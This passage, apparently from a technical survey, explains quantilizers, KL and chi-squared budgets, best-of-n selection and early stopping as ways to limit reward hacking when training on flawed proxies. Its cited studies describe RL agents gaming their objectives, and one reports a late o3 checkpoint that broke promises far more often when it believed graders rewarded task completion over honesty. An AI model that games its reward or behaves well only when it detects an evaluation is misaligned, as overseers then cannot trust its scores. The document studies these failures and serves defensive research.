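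If the base distribution treated all listed plans as equally likely, a planner could crowd everything else out of the top tenth by listing thousands of trivial variations of one dangerous plan. Weighting plans by how likely people are to carry them out solves this problem, because the variations have to share the small probability that people would carry out the dangerous plan at all.

The base distribution also has to contain enough good options. If the only way to score highly is to exploit a flaw in the objective, the top fraction will consist of exploits whatever q is. If the base distribution consists of mediocre actions, a cautious choice of q will produce mediocre results. MIRI reports that Taylor also found that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have either very high or very low expected utility.

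### When imitating or maximizing does better

The guarantee assumes that the proxy's mistakes can only hurt. Carey (2019) drops this assumption in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* He splits true reward into the proxy and a hidden part that the designer failed to write down. He assumes the human demonstrations are decent, meaning that the hidden part averages at least −k over them.

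Quantilizing gives the best guarantee if the hidden part can be arbitrarily bad but has a limit on how good it can be. When the hidden part can never be positive, that guarantee is the average proxy reward of the selected actions minus k/q, as in the table above. If the actions hardly differ in proxy reward, selecting among them gains little, and the best q may still be 1, which is plain imitation.

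If the hidden part can be arbitrarily good but never worse than −c, quantilizing gives a worse guarantee than the better of maximizing and imitating. Maximizing guarantees the highest available proxy reward minus c, and imitating guarantees the average proxy reward minus k.

If the hidden part has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation guarantees anything. An engineer's inspections, for example, might score as wasted time under the proxy but occasionally prevent a disaster. Those inspections could make the engineer's average good even though many other habits did harm, and a quantilizer that dropped them would keep the harm without the benefit that outweighed it. General-purpose systems are probably closer to this case than to the one in which quantilizing is best, because their actions can have large side effects, both good and bad.

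Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed objectives. In one, a car had to get over a hill but earned proxy reward for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward but earned proxy reward for leaning forward. In the third, a pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. Carey built the quantilizers by training a network to imitate only the top-scoring fraction of human games, and compared them with imitation of all the games and with ordinary reinforcement learning.

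The quantilizers beat reinforcement learning on all three tasks because reinforcement learning gamed the objective each time. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better on the hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore too strong. The theoretical guarantee applied only to the pinball game, yet the quantilizers did best on the robot.

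A shortage of data may explain part of this. Carey had 3,835 demonstrations for the robot, 901 for the car and 380 for pinball, so the top 1% was about 38, 9 and 4 games, and a network can't learn much from four games of pinball. A quantilizer that learns from demonstrations discards most of its data, and the stricter the selection, the worse it can approximate the distribution the guarantee describes.

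### Long sequences of choices

Taylor's bound covers a single choice, and MIRI lists repeated games among the situations that ordinary quantilizers handle poorly. If an agent quantilizes each of ten choices with q = 0.1, each choice can become ten times as likely as under the base distribution, and a particular sequence of ten can become ten billion times as likely. If each step of a plan is slightly unusual, so that people would carry out the whole plan only once in ten billion attempts, it could still become the agent's normal behaviour.

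If the harm from each step depended only on that step, the harms would add up, and the total would stay within ten times the human total. This limit can fail when individually harmless steps combine to cause harm. For example, a trading agent that quantilized each day's trades might build up a position over weeks that no human trader would have held.

The agent could instead quantilize over whole plans, which limits the factor to 1/q however long the plan is. It could still act one step at a time if it took each step with the probability that the quantilized set of plans implies, given the steps already taken. But that probability is hard to compute, and the agent can then optimize very little at each step. With equal strictness at each of a hundred choices, keeping the joint factor at 100 would require a q of about 0.955, so the agent would only discard the worst 4.5% of its options each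 time.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent that moves between states by taking actions. It replaces the unknown cost with an unknown penalty in the reward function and gives a polynomial-time algorithm, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder to compute than ordinary optimization. It generalizes the case in which the costs of separate steps are independent, so if a combination of steps causes the harm, the state description must include enough history to reveal that combination.

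### Successors that don't quantilize

Limiting one system does little good if it builds another without the limit. This is a standard objection to satisficing, because building a maximizer is an excellent way to get a good enough result. A quantilizer also has no particular reason to make its successors quantilize, or to keep quantilizing when it modifies itself.

MIRI replies that maximizing is not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If handing a decision to a maximizer is very unlikely under the base distribution, a quantilizer will rarely do it, even when it would score very well. This reply works for a system that imitates a stock trader, who seldom writes powerful optimizers. It works less well for a system that imitates machine learning engineers, who routinely train systems to maximize scores. Some researchers would add a penalty for plans that give the system much more power than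 the developer expected, but the developer would have to specify that penalty correctly too.

### What researchers have built

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) analyses agents that see a false reward in some states, such as a cleaning robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower. It proves that no agent can be sure of doing well without some assumption about the corruption. Without one, the robot cannot tell whether the shower is the only place where its reward is genuine.

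Their quantilizing agent explores every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, and stays there. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, and high rewards are common enough, the agent loses at most about 6% of the maximum reward in the long run. Agents that pursue the highest observed reward can lose nearly all of it under the same conditions. The bound relies on the assumption that the agent can stay in any state it chooses, which the researchers acknowledge is rarely true outside toy problems.

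They tested the idea on a small grid with one, two or four goal tiles, each worth 0.9, and one corrupt tile that appeared to be worth 1 but was worth nothing. Every other tile was worth 0.1. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each.

| Goal tiles | Ordinary reinforcement learning (Q-learning) | Quantilizers with three different thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 to 0.38 |
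| 2 | 0.03 | 0.50 to 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.67 to 0.77 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. With four goal tiles, a random choice among the five tiles that look good should earn 0.72 on average, which is close to what the quantilizers earned. With one goal tile it should earn 0.45, and the quantilizers earned less. The experiment can't show how to set the threshold, because all three thresholds fall between 0.1 and 0.9 and should therefore admit the same tiles. Results also varied widely from run to run, because each agent chose one tile at random and stayed there. Quantilizing has this drawback in general, since its guarantee covers only the average harm.

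For more realistic problems, Everitt and colleagues found that choosing randomly among high-scoring policies isn't enough, because many of those policies may get their reward from the same corrupt state. Their general agent chooses among policies that get reward from separate sets of states, but they describe it as unsuitable for practical use. Aspiration-based designs move further away from ranking by having the developer specify a range for the expected score and the agent look for a policy that falls within it. Unlike a satisficer's minimum, a range also excludes plans that score far too high.

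For a language model that produces one answer at a time, a quantilizer is easy to approximate. The developer draws 10,000 answers from the reference policy, scores them, and returns a random one from the top 100. Best-of-n is simpler and has a similar guarantee. Its answer is one of n draws, so the harm from that answer can't exceed the total harm from all n, which averages n times the harm from a single draw. Best-of-100 therefore has the same worst-case factor, 100, as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. The quantilizer's answers rank higher, in the top 0.5% on average, compared with the top 1% for best-of-100.

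Recent trials have mostly softened best-of-n instead of using a quantilizer. Soft best-of-n draws n candidates and picks one at random, favouring those with higher scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that true reward must rise and then fall under a broad class of selection methods that includes best-of-n. It also introduces HedgeTune, an algorithm for finding the setting where true reward peaks. HedgeTune helps a developer who wants to stop at the peak, but it provides no margin below it.

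*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applied soft selection to models that control robots. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. With 75 candidates per decision, the better settings raised this rate by 8 to 9 percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of the gain. No single setting was best for both task completion and safety violations under every type of scoring error, and the paper calls the method a modest mitigation.

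*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) changes the score instead of the strength of selection. It subtracts a penalty that is small for typical answers and large for unusual ones, so an answer unlike anything the reward model learned from needs a much higher initial score to be chosen. This addresses extremal failure more directly than a cap does, but it depends on identifying unusual answers correctly, whereas the 1/q bound holds whatever the harmful answers look like.

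These methods all select among finished outputs, so the number of samples they need rises quickly as the cutoff gets stricter. A quantilizer with q = 0.0001 needs about 10,000 draws for every candidate that makes the cut. To avoid drawing so many samples, a developer would have to train a model to behave like a quantilizer. In a discussion on its newsletter, the research organization Forethought called such training an open problem.

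## Setting a KL budget

When developers train a model against a reward instead of selecting among finished outputs, they usually limit its KL divergence from the reference policy. The divergence takes little compute to measure, and training can approach the limit in small steps. But a KL budget guarantees much less than a quantilizer does, and a team that replaces its reward model can loosen the limit without noticing.

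### Constraint and penalty

A KL budget asks for the policy with the highest average proxy reward among all policies within K nats of the reference policy:

maximize E[proxy reward] subject to KL ≤ K.

Most training code uses a penalty instead and maximizes

E[proxy reward] − λ · KL.

Training moves the policy further from the reference as long as each additional nat of divergence raises the proxy reward by at least λ. A higher λ leads to a smaller divergence, so the right λ gives the same policy as a budget of K.

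*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) uses a Lagrange multiplier to derive the best policy under the penalty. This policy multiplies the reference probability of each output by exp(r/λ), where r is the output's proxy reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. Since λ appears only in the ratio r/λ, doubling every proxy reward has the same effect as halving λ.

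The divergence that a fixed λ allows therefore depends on the spread of the reward model's scores. If the scores of the reference policy's answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the best policy under the penalty has a divergence of s²/(2λ²). If the chatbot team's old reward model had s = 1, a λ of 0.25 would have produced the team's limit of 8 nats. If the new reward model has s = 1.5, the same λ allows 18 nats, well past the 12.3 nats at which true reward was estimated to peak with the new data.

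Better reward models often spread their scores more widely. Developers usually fit them with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two scores is the log odds that an annotator prefers the first answer. A difference of 1 means a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 means 88%. When more data moves the predicted probabilities closer to 0% or 100%, the scores move apart.

If scores are normally distributed, the divergence stays at K nats when λ equals s/√(2K), which would be 0.375 for the chatbot team's new reward model. For real scores this is only a starting value, because the exponential multiplier makes the divergence depend heavily on the few highest scores. Two reward models with the same standard deviation can therefore lead to different divergences. Developers often avoid this problem by adjusting λ during training to hold the divergence near a target, as Kwa, Thomas and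 Garriga-Alonso (2024) note in *Catastrophic Goodhart*.

Best-of-n doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the order of the scores. Its divergence is still ln n − (n − 1)/n, or slightly less if some candidates tie. Except for the smallest budgets, a budget of K nats allows n up to about e^(K + 1), which is 270 for 4.6 nats and 8,100 for 8 nats.

A KL budget also needs a clear unit, either nats per answer or nats per token. The divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the divergences for its tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. A budget of 8 nats for a 400-token answer is therefore an average of 0.02 nats per token. If training doubles the length of the answers, a budget of 0.02 nats per token allows 16 nats per answer.

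### What the penalty adds to stopping

The KL penalty limits how far training moves the policy from the reference, but Gao and colleagues found no sign that it also steers training toward better answers. They ran reinforcement learning with several penalty weights, using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. Whatever the weight, true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from the reference. The penalty made true reward level off sooner, which had the same effect as stopping the run early.

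At any given divergence, the penalized runs had a higher proxy reward than the unpenalized ones but no measurable gain in true reward, so the gap between the two rewards was larger. The researchers therefore switched the penalty off in all their other experiments. They caution that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (the settings a developer chooses before training) and say they had seen some evidence of this.

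If the finding holds elsewhere, the safety of a KL-limited run depends on the value of K, not on how the developer enforces it. A developer who compared penalized and unpenalized runs by proxy reward would also favour the penalized ones for no real benefit. The penalty is still useful because it lets a run settle at a chosen divergence, so nobody has to stop it at the right moment. Some published training recipes omit the penalty.

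Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm in these experiments, already discourages large steps away from a recent version of the policy, which also slows drift from the original reference. Gao and colleagues observed that this seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, but they could not explain why.

### What a budget still allows

Limiting KL divergence doesn't cap how much more likely a single output can become. With a budget of 4.6 nats, an output that has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy can rise to about 38%. That output contributes 0.38 × ln 380,000, or about 4.9 nats, to the divergence, and the other outputs contribute about −0.3 nats because they become less likely. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has the same divergence but can't raise that output's probability above one in 10,000.

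Training will use the budget this way only if the rare output scores high enough. If all other outputs had the same score, the rare one would have to score about 13λ higher to reach 38%. An exploit that scores slightly higher than a good answer would stay rare, but one that scores far above the reward model's normal range could make up most of the outputs.

A small KL budget does not protect against a proxy that scores common outputs wrongly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example with five possible outputs. The reference policy produces the worst output half the time, and a flawed proxy scores it 0.90 although its true reward is 0. Even an optimizer that can adjust the policy in only one direction, by a limited amount, cuts the average true reward from 0.31 to 0.04 while moving the policy only about 0.44 nats.

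Wahi also shows that if the proxy's error always lies within a range of width M, a budget of K nats guarantees that the average error grows by at most M√(K/2) compared with the reference policy. At 8 nats this limit is 2M, but the average can't change by more than M anyway, so the bound is informative only below 2 nats. To guarantee growth of at most a tenth of M, the budget would have to be 0.02 nats.

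Measurement error also weakens a KL budget. Training code estimates the divergence by averaging the log probability ratio over a sample of answers, and it commonly clips this ratio so that a few extreme samples don't destabilize training. Tang, Chen and He analyse this practice in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026). Clipping reduces noise but introduces an error that more samples can't remove. If the code clipped the log ratio at 5, the policy that had raised a one-in-a-million output to 38% would appear to have moved 1.6 nats instead of 4.6.

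### Heavy-tailed errors

With some proxy rewards, a KL budget can fail no matter how small it is. Kwa and colleagues prove this for proxy rewards with a heavy tail under the reference policy, meaning that the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Financial returns are a familiar example of a heavy tail.

The proof constructs a policy that occasionally produces an extreme output:

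1. Choose a gain c in average proxy reward and a very high threshold t.
2. Raise the probability of a reward above t to c/t, in proportion to the reference probabilities, and leave the policy otherwise unchanged apart from rescaling. This adds about c or more to the average.
3. Raise t. The extreme outputs become rarer under the reference policy, but the new policy also produces them less often, and the divergence shrinks towards zero.

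Suppose the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³ under the reference policy, and a new policy raises the average reward by 10 by making rewards above t more likely. The KL divergence is about 0.15 nats if t is 1,000 and about 0.0003 nats if t is a million. If the probability were e^(−t) instead, the KL divergence would stay near 10 nats however high t was.

The new policy behaves like the reference policy except for its rare extreme outputs, so average true reward hardly changes if true reward has a light tail. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, but the name overstates the result, which is that optimizing ends up no better than not optimizing.

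The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under a penalty with a fixed weight, proxy reward and divergence are more likely to grow together, and true reward may grow with them. They are more pessimistic about capping divergence. They imagine a policy that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the proxy, and how severe each exploit is. Once the exploits are severe, making them less frequent lowers proxy reward a lot, while reducing ordinary quality lowers it only a little. Under a cap, the policy would therefore reduce ordinary quality first. This argument relies on a toy model, and they claim only that the outcome is likely.

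The theoretical results are much better for light-tailed errors. If the error is also independent of the true reward, and true reward has no upper limit, then true reward grows without bound as λ approaches zero. This seems to contradict the declines that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails in practice, and that policies optimized for high error also pick up features people dislike.

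A proxy with unbiased, light-tailed error can still fail if the error depends on the true reward. Suppose true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exact except for answers within one standard deviation of average, where its noise has a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then come almost entirely from answers in that middle range with large positive noise. No matter how strict the selection is, the average true reward of the selected answers can't go far beyond one standard deviation above average.

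To see which kind of tail real reward models have, the researchers examined one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot were roughly normal, and so were the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. The larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for strings with unusually high scores, but using the best one for 1% of outputs would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02 and used over 13 nats of the KL budget.

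These results suggest light tails, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings. Also, a light-tailed score makes a light-tailed error likely, not certain. A developer can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward. Capping works well for a reward model whose extreme scores mean nothing, but badly for goals that are heavy-tailed themselves. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

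### Limits based on chi-squared divergence

Several researchers propose replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence. For each output, it takes the ratio of the new probability to the reference probability, subtracts 1 and squares the result, then averages over the reference policy's outputs. This penalizes large ratios far more heavily than KL, which uses the logarithm of the ratio.

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a chi-squared divergence of 99. The table shows how common a rare output can become if each limit is set to this quantilizer's value.

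| Limit | Output with a reference probability of one in a million | Output with a reference probability of one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of 4.6 nats | 38% | 25% |
| Chi-squared divergence of 99 | 1% | 0.03% |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.00001% |

Making the output a thousand times rarer barely changes what the KL budget allows. The chi-squared limit also protects against many heavy-tailed errors. The average of any quantity can move by at most its standard deviation times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. Under this limit, the construction by Kwa and colleagues therefore fails whenever the proxy's variance is finite, as in the 1/t³ example.

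*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues for adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. If rewards run from 0 to R, a KL penalty of weight λ alone can let an output become about exp(R/λ) times as likely. Adding the chi-squared penalty limits that factor to at most about 1 + R/λ. For R = 1 and λ = 0.05, the factor is about 485 million with the KL penalty alone and roughly 20 with both.

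The example has one safe answer, which has a true reward of 0.5 and which the reference policy gives half the time. Two rare answers each have a probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. One has a true reward of 1, while the other and all remaining answers have a true reward of 0. There is a fair chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, so the reward model may score the worthless one highest. If it does, a KL penalty with weight λ = 0.05 and n = 1,000 produces a policy that gives the worthless answer 96% of the time. Adding the chi-squared penalty with the same weight reduces this to about 0.5%, and the policy gives the safe answer almost every time.

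A larger λ would make the KL penalty work here. With λ = 0.2, the policy would give the worthless rare answer only 1% of the time and the safe one 91% of the time. Huang and colleagues also give a more elaborate example in which no λ works.

Huang and colleagues' algorithm, χPO, changes one line of direct preference optimization, a method that trains directly on comparisons. They prove that χPO does nearly as well as any policy whose answers the data cover well, whereas the guarantees for ordinary direct preference optimization depend on how well the data cover every policy it might choose. But the best λ for χPO depends on quantities the developer doesn't know, and they say it is unclear how to choose λ from data.

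The chi-squared divergence can also be used to calculate how much a better reward model helps. Tang and colleagues prove that the proxy's average error under the new policy is at most ε√(1 + χ²), where ε is the root-mean-square error on the data distribution used to train the reward model and χ² measures the new policy's distance from that distribution. If a better reward model halves ε, a developer can keep the same chi-squared limit and halve the error bound, or keep the old error bound and let 1 + χ² grow fourfold.

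But the bound is loose at the divergences that language model training often reaches. For a policy 8 nats from the reference, 1 + χ² is at least e^8, or about 3,000, so the multiplier on ε is at least 55. With scores between 0 and 1 and an ε of 0.05, the guaranteed maximum error would be 2.7, which is useless because the error can't exceed 1 anyway. The developer also can't observe ε directly from comparisons.

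Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, measure the quality of a proxy by its correlation r with the true reward under the reference policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed correlates with short commutes as long as cars drive the way people normally do. Measure both rewards in standard deviations, and let G be the gain in average proxy reward over the reference policy. The gain in true reward is then at least

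(G − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

The square root bounds how much of G could come from the part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with true reward. If G is 3 at a chi-squared divergence of 16, the formula gives −0.33 for r = 0.6, so the policy might be worse than the reference. Raising r to 0.8 gives 0.75, which guarantees an improvement at the same divergence.

The formula also suggests a limit that adjusts to the proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) explains that the implied penalty weight is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). Unlike a fixed λ, this weight corrects for the scale of the scores. But it also falls by a quarter when the correlation r rises from 0.6 to 0.8, so part of the improvement in the proxy is used to optimize harder. A developer who wants a fixed limit should correct the weight for scale but not lower it as the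 correlation improves.

Laidlaw and colleagues limit changes in the states an agent visits as well as the actions it takes there. A driving agent that turns the wheel slightly further than people do takes nearly the same actions, but it may end up off the road. In simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, and in RLHF, limiting the distribution of states and actions gave a higher true reward than limiting actions alone. In some of these settings, it was hard to find a penalty on actions that both prevented reward hacking and left room for improvement. Chi-squared penalties were usually less sensitive to the choice of weight than KL penalties and often achieved a higher true reward.

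### When the reference policy is only an imitation

Like quantilizers, all these limits are only as good as the policy they start from. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* explains why an imitation of a trustworthy person may not be good enough. It considers a Bayesian imitator, an idealized model that averages the predictions of many hypotheses about how the person behaves, giving more weight to those that better fit the person's past actions.

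Suppose the system enters a situation unlike anything in its data. The imitator gives a weight of 99.9% to hypotheses under which the person would never take a certain harmful course of action, and 0.1% to a hypothesis under which the person would. A policy that always follows the unlikely hypothesis has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, because the imitator gives any sequence of outputs at least a thousandth of the probability that the unlikely hypothesis gives it. This limit covers the whole sequence, however long it is. After a few harmful steps, the imitator's weight shifts toward the unlikely hypothesis, which makes further harmful steps more probable under the imitator.

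An 8-nat budget would allow all of this, even though the divergence from the real person would be infinite. The paper sums up the rule this budget enforces as "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do". In unfamiliar situations, the imitator has very little information about what the person would never do.

The paper's remedy is a pessimistic imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible hypotheses assigns. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and the remainder is the chance that the system asks a human. With suitable settings, limiting divergence from this imitator is at least as strict as limiting divergence from the trusted person. This limit can be far too strict, because if the plausible hypotheses disagree completely, every action gets zero probability and no policy stays within any finite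 budget.

Language models only approximate Bayesian imitators, so nobody knows how many nats of KL divergence a harmful policy of this kind would require in practice. The argument is still a reason to distrust small budgets in new situations, such as when a developer gives a chatbot tools it has never used.

### Optimization that the budget doesn't count

Even a well-chosen KL budget limits only the divergence that the team measures. Optimization pressure can increase in several ways while that measurement stays the same.

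The simplest case is a switch from reinforcement learning to best-of-n. Reinforcement learning uses far more divergence for the same improvement, so a team that kept its budget in nats after the switch would optimize much harder. When Gao and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning and no KL penalty, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The team could notice the problem because the proxy reward would rise well above its old level. In the experiments, the two methods differed much less in how true reward related to proxy reward than in how it related to divergence, although with reinforcement learning the true reward fell further short of the proxy at first and reached a higher peak.

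Some long training runs replace the reference policy partway through. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes runs in which progress levelled off while the KL divergence suddenly rose, and one in which scores on competitive programming problems dropped sharply. The researchers continued training after a hard reset, which included replacing the reference policy used in the penalty. ProRL, a 2025 method for prolonged reinforcement learning, periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model. Without these replacements, the accumulated penalty would dominate the objective and stall learning after a few hundred steps, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

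Resetting the reference policy solves a training problem, but each reset also renews the KL budget. If successive stages push in the same direction and scores are normally distributed, the square roots of the divergences add up. Four stages of 2 nats each then leave the model 32 nats from where it started, although the logged divergence never exceeds 2 and falls to zero at each reset. A team can find the total by measuring the final model's divergence from the original reference policy.

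A stronger base model increases optimization pressure even without a reset. Suppose the old model used a certain exploit in one answer out of a million, and the new one uses it in one out of 1,000. Using the exploit in every answer once required 13.8 nats of divergence and now requires 6.9, so an 8-nat budget no longer prevents it. If the new base model learned from the old chatbot's answers, it also starts with some of the earlier optimization, even though its measured divergence is zero. Before training the new model against the reward model, a team can look for both effects by checking how often it already exploits the reward model.

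Optimization can also change a model's prompts, its memory or the selection of its outputs instead of its weights. Wahi describes a production system in which an automated prompt change raised an AI judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system had not become more precise at finding defects. A KL penalty in training would not have detected this, because the weights never changed.

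Teams sometimes limit how many edits a prompt may receive, but Wahi points out that this is not a KL budget. A single line can change behaviour substantially, one edit can replace a large block of text, and many small edits can add up. The effects of edits are harder to inspect than the text, but a team can measure them by sampling answers with the new prompt and comparing the answers' probabilities under the new and original prompts.

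Best-of-n selection can add more KL divergence when applied to a trained model than when applied to the reference policy. Best-of-16 moves the reference policy only 1.8 nats. If training has already moved the model 8 nats using the same reward model, and scores are normally distributed, best-of-16 raises the total divergence from the reference to about 17 nats, because selection favours the answers that training had already made more likely.

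### Keeping the budget when the reward model changes

A team that wants to keep its old limit should hold the measured divergence constant and let λ change. For the chatbot team, with its limit of 8 nats, the procedure could look like this:

1. Record the divergence that the old chatbot actually reached, along with the reference policy, the test prompts, the sampling settings and whether the figure is per answer or per token.
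2. Score the same set of reference answers with both reward models. For each prompt, compute the standard deviation of the scores, and multiply λ by the typical ratio of new to old. If the training code already standardizes the scores, start with the old λ.
3. Train against the new reward model, and measure the divergence from the original reference policy on prompts not used in training, without clipping. Tang and colleagues show that more answers per prompt can't make up for too few prompts. If the divergence settles above 8 nats, repeat the run with a higher λ or stop it when it reaches 8.
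4. Measure the complete system that users will get, including its prompt, memory and output selection. For best-of-n, average the log ratio between the trained model and the reference over the selected answers, and add ln n − (n − 1)/n.
5. Read the answers with the largest log ratios. A few outputs may have become thousands of times more likely without moving the average much.
6. If the training method or the base model has changed as well, run new trials to choose K, because 8 nats no longer means the same amount of optimization.

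## Stopping training early

A developer can also limit optimization by stopping a training run early. This is similar to setting a KL budget, since Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted like early stopping. But a stopping rule can also depend on evidence that arrives during the run.

Some developers stop training at a step count or proxy reward they chose in advance. Others stop when an evaluation that the training doesn't optimize shows the model getting worse. A developer can also assume a bound on how wrong the proxy is and calculate when further training might do harm. If the reward model improves, a preset stopping point stays roughly the same, while an evaluation lets training continue to the new peak in performance. A calculated stopping point moves only if the developer tightens the bound.

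### Preset step counts and scores

An outsider can easily check a step count, but fixing the number of steps doesn't fix the amount of optimization, because reward models differ in how fast they move the policy. *SimHack* (2026) recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems and found that the onset of reward hacking depended on the training recipe, the model's initial tendency to hack, and chance. Hacking began sooner when the model sampled more answers per prompt. So if a pilot run starts hacking at step 1,000, the team can't assume that step 800 will be safe next time. The paper also introduces a simulator that predicts the range of onset times for a new recipe more accurately than five real runs did.

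A preset proxy reward means little as a stopping point unless the old and new reward models share a scale. Even then, it allows slightly more optimization under the better model. In the earlier example, where a better reward model halved the noise, a proxy reward of 2 above average is a 1-in-13 result under the old model and a 1-in-20 result under the new one. Stopping at 2 both times raises the expected true reward from 1.00 to 1.33 and cuts the shortfall from 1.00 to 0.67. Stopping at a 1-in-13 result both times would have cut the shortfall to 0.58.

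### Stopping when an evaluation drops

In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose ending a run after two consecutive drops on an independent evaluation and keeping the best checkpoint (saved copy of the model). They tested this in a simulator of a cloud training platform, where about 60% of RLHF runs peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined, while the rest kept improving.

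The rule caught 99.3% of the declining runs, and 98.3% of the runs it stopped were declining. Stopping every RLHF run at the halfway point caught all the declining runs, but only 57.1% of the runs it stopped were declining. Zhang and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 64.5% for this cruder rule. That figure seems to include healthy training jobs of other kinds, because the rate would be 100% if it covered only RLHF runs.

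The researchers wrote these curves themselves, so the results are weak evidence of how often the rule would succeed on real ones, but they show how much the timing of evaluations matters. If a model is evaluated after every 15% of the run and peaks at 60%, its second drop appears at 90%. A rule that waited for four drops almost never stopped a run, because too few evaluations remained after the peak.

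Going back to the best checkpoint undoes the damage to a chatbot's answers, but it can't undo what an agent did in the outside world during training. It also sets the limit at the measured peak, with no safety margin. A team that wants a margin has to go back to an earlier checkpoint, such as the one where the divergence reached the old limit.

Stopping early sometimes gives little protection against over-optimization. *ViCo* (2026), which trains a model to write code that reproduces charts, extended training to 2,000 steps, twice the usual length. Independent scores from GPT-4o rose along with the reward and slipped only from 3.6 to 3.5 after step 1,500. The paper attributes this stability to a reward based on the chart's structure instead of a neural network's unconstrained judgement, and recommends stopping between 1,000 and 1,500 steps to save computation.

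Image generators have fared worse. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that training on several rewards at once delayed hacking, but that shortcuts could still take over in a long enough run. It therefore calls early stopping "an important practical safeguard". *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) shows an image generator's gold score falling continuously while the proxy score rises, but warns that early stopping may leave the model under-optimized. The paper doesn't measure how much improvement is lost, and it is presenting an alternative, which is to repair the clipping that is supposed to restrain large training updates. With the repair, the gold score stayed stable at a comparable proxy score.

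*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) argues that early stopping keeps an image generator from collapsing but doesn't remove the causes of reward hacking. This is a good reason to fix the causes, but a developer who does so can still stop early in case some remain.

A more serious problem is that a model can keep doing well on an evaluation while its reasons for behaving well change. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared an early and a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities training run without safety training. The researchers trained copies of each checkpoint on synthetic documents. One set described graders as rewarding task completion and OpenAI's leadership as preferring honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences.

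The late checkpoint broke its promises 87% of the time if it had learned from documents that graders reward task completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that they reward honesty. With the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced broken promises well below the original rate. This is only one run, but it suggests that the model's honesty came to depend on what it had learned graders reward. If such a model recognizes an evaluation as a test of honesty, its score may stay high and the team may not notice the problem.

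### Rewards as directions

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that requires no measurements of true reward during training. The developer needs only an upper bound on how far the proxy differs from the true reward.

They study agents with a finite number of states and actions. For each action in each state, they record how often a policy takes it, counting later steps less. This list of frequencies is the policy's occupancy measure, written η. A reward function R assigns a number to each state–action pair, so the policy's expected return is η · R, the sum of each frequency times its reward.

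Every policy is then a point in a space with one dimension per state–action pair, and every reward function is a direction in that space. Let θ be the angle between the proxy and the true reward, measured after removing any part of either reward that contributes the same amount under every policy. If θ is 0°, the two rewards rank all policies identically, and if it is 90°, moving straight in the proxy's direction leaves true reward unchanged.

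The points that policies can reach form a solid with flat faces, because no action can have a negative frequency and the frequencies have to fit the way the environment works. Suppose training starts inside the solid and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. At first it moves along the proxy's direction, which also raises true reward if θ is less than 90°. Then it hits a face, perhaps because the agent has stopped taking some action and can't take it any less often. From there, training slides along the face in a new direction, which may lower true reward.

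Let α be the angle between the direction of travel and the proxy. As training reaches more faces, α grows and the proxy rises more slowly per unit of distance. This explains why true reward can fall after rising for a while, and why the risk increases with optimization.

Theorem 1 gives the condition for danger. When training moves from policy A to policy B, the true reward could fall, for at least one reward function within θ of the proxy, exactly when

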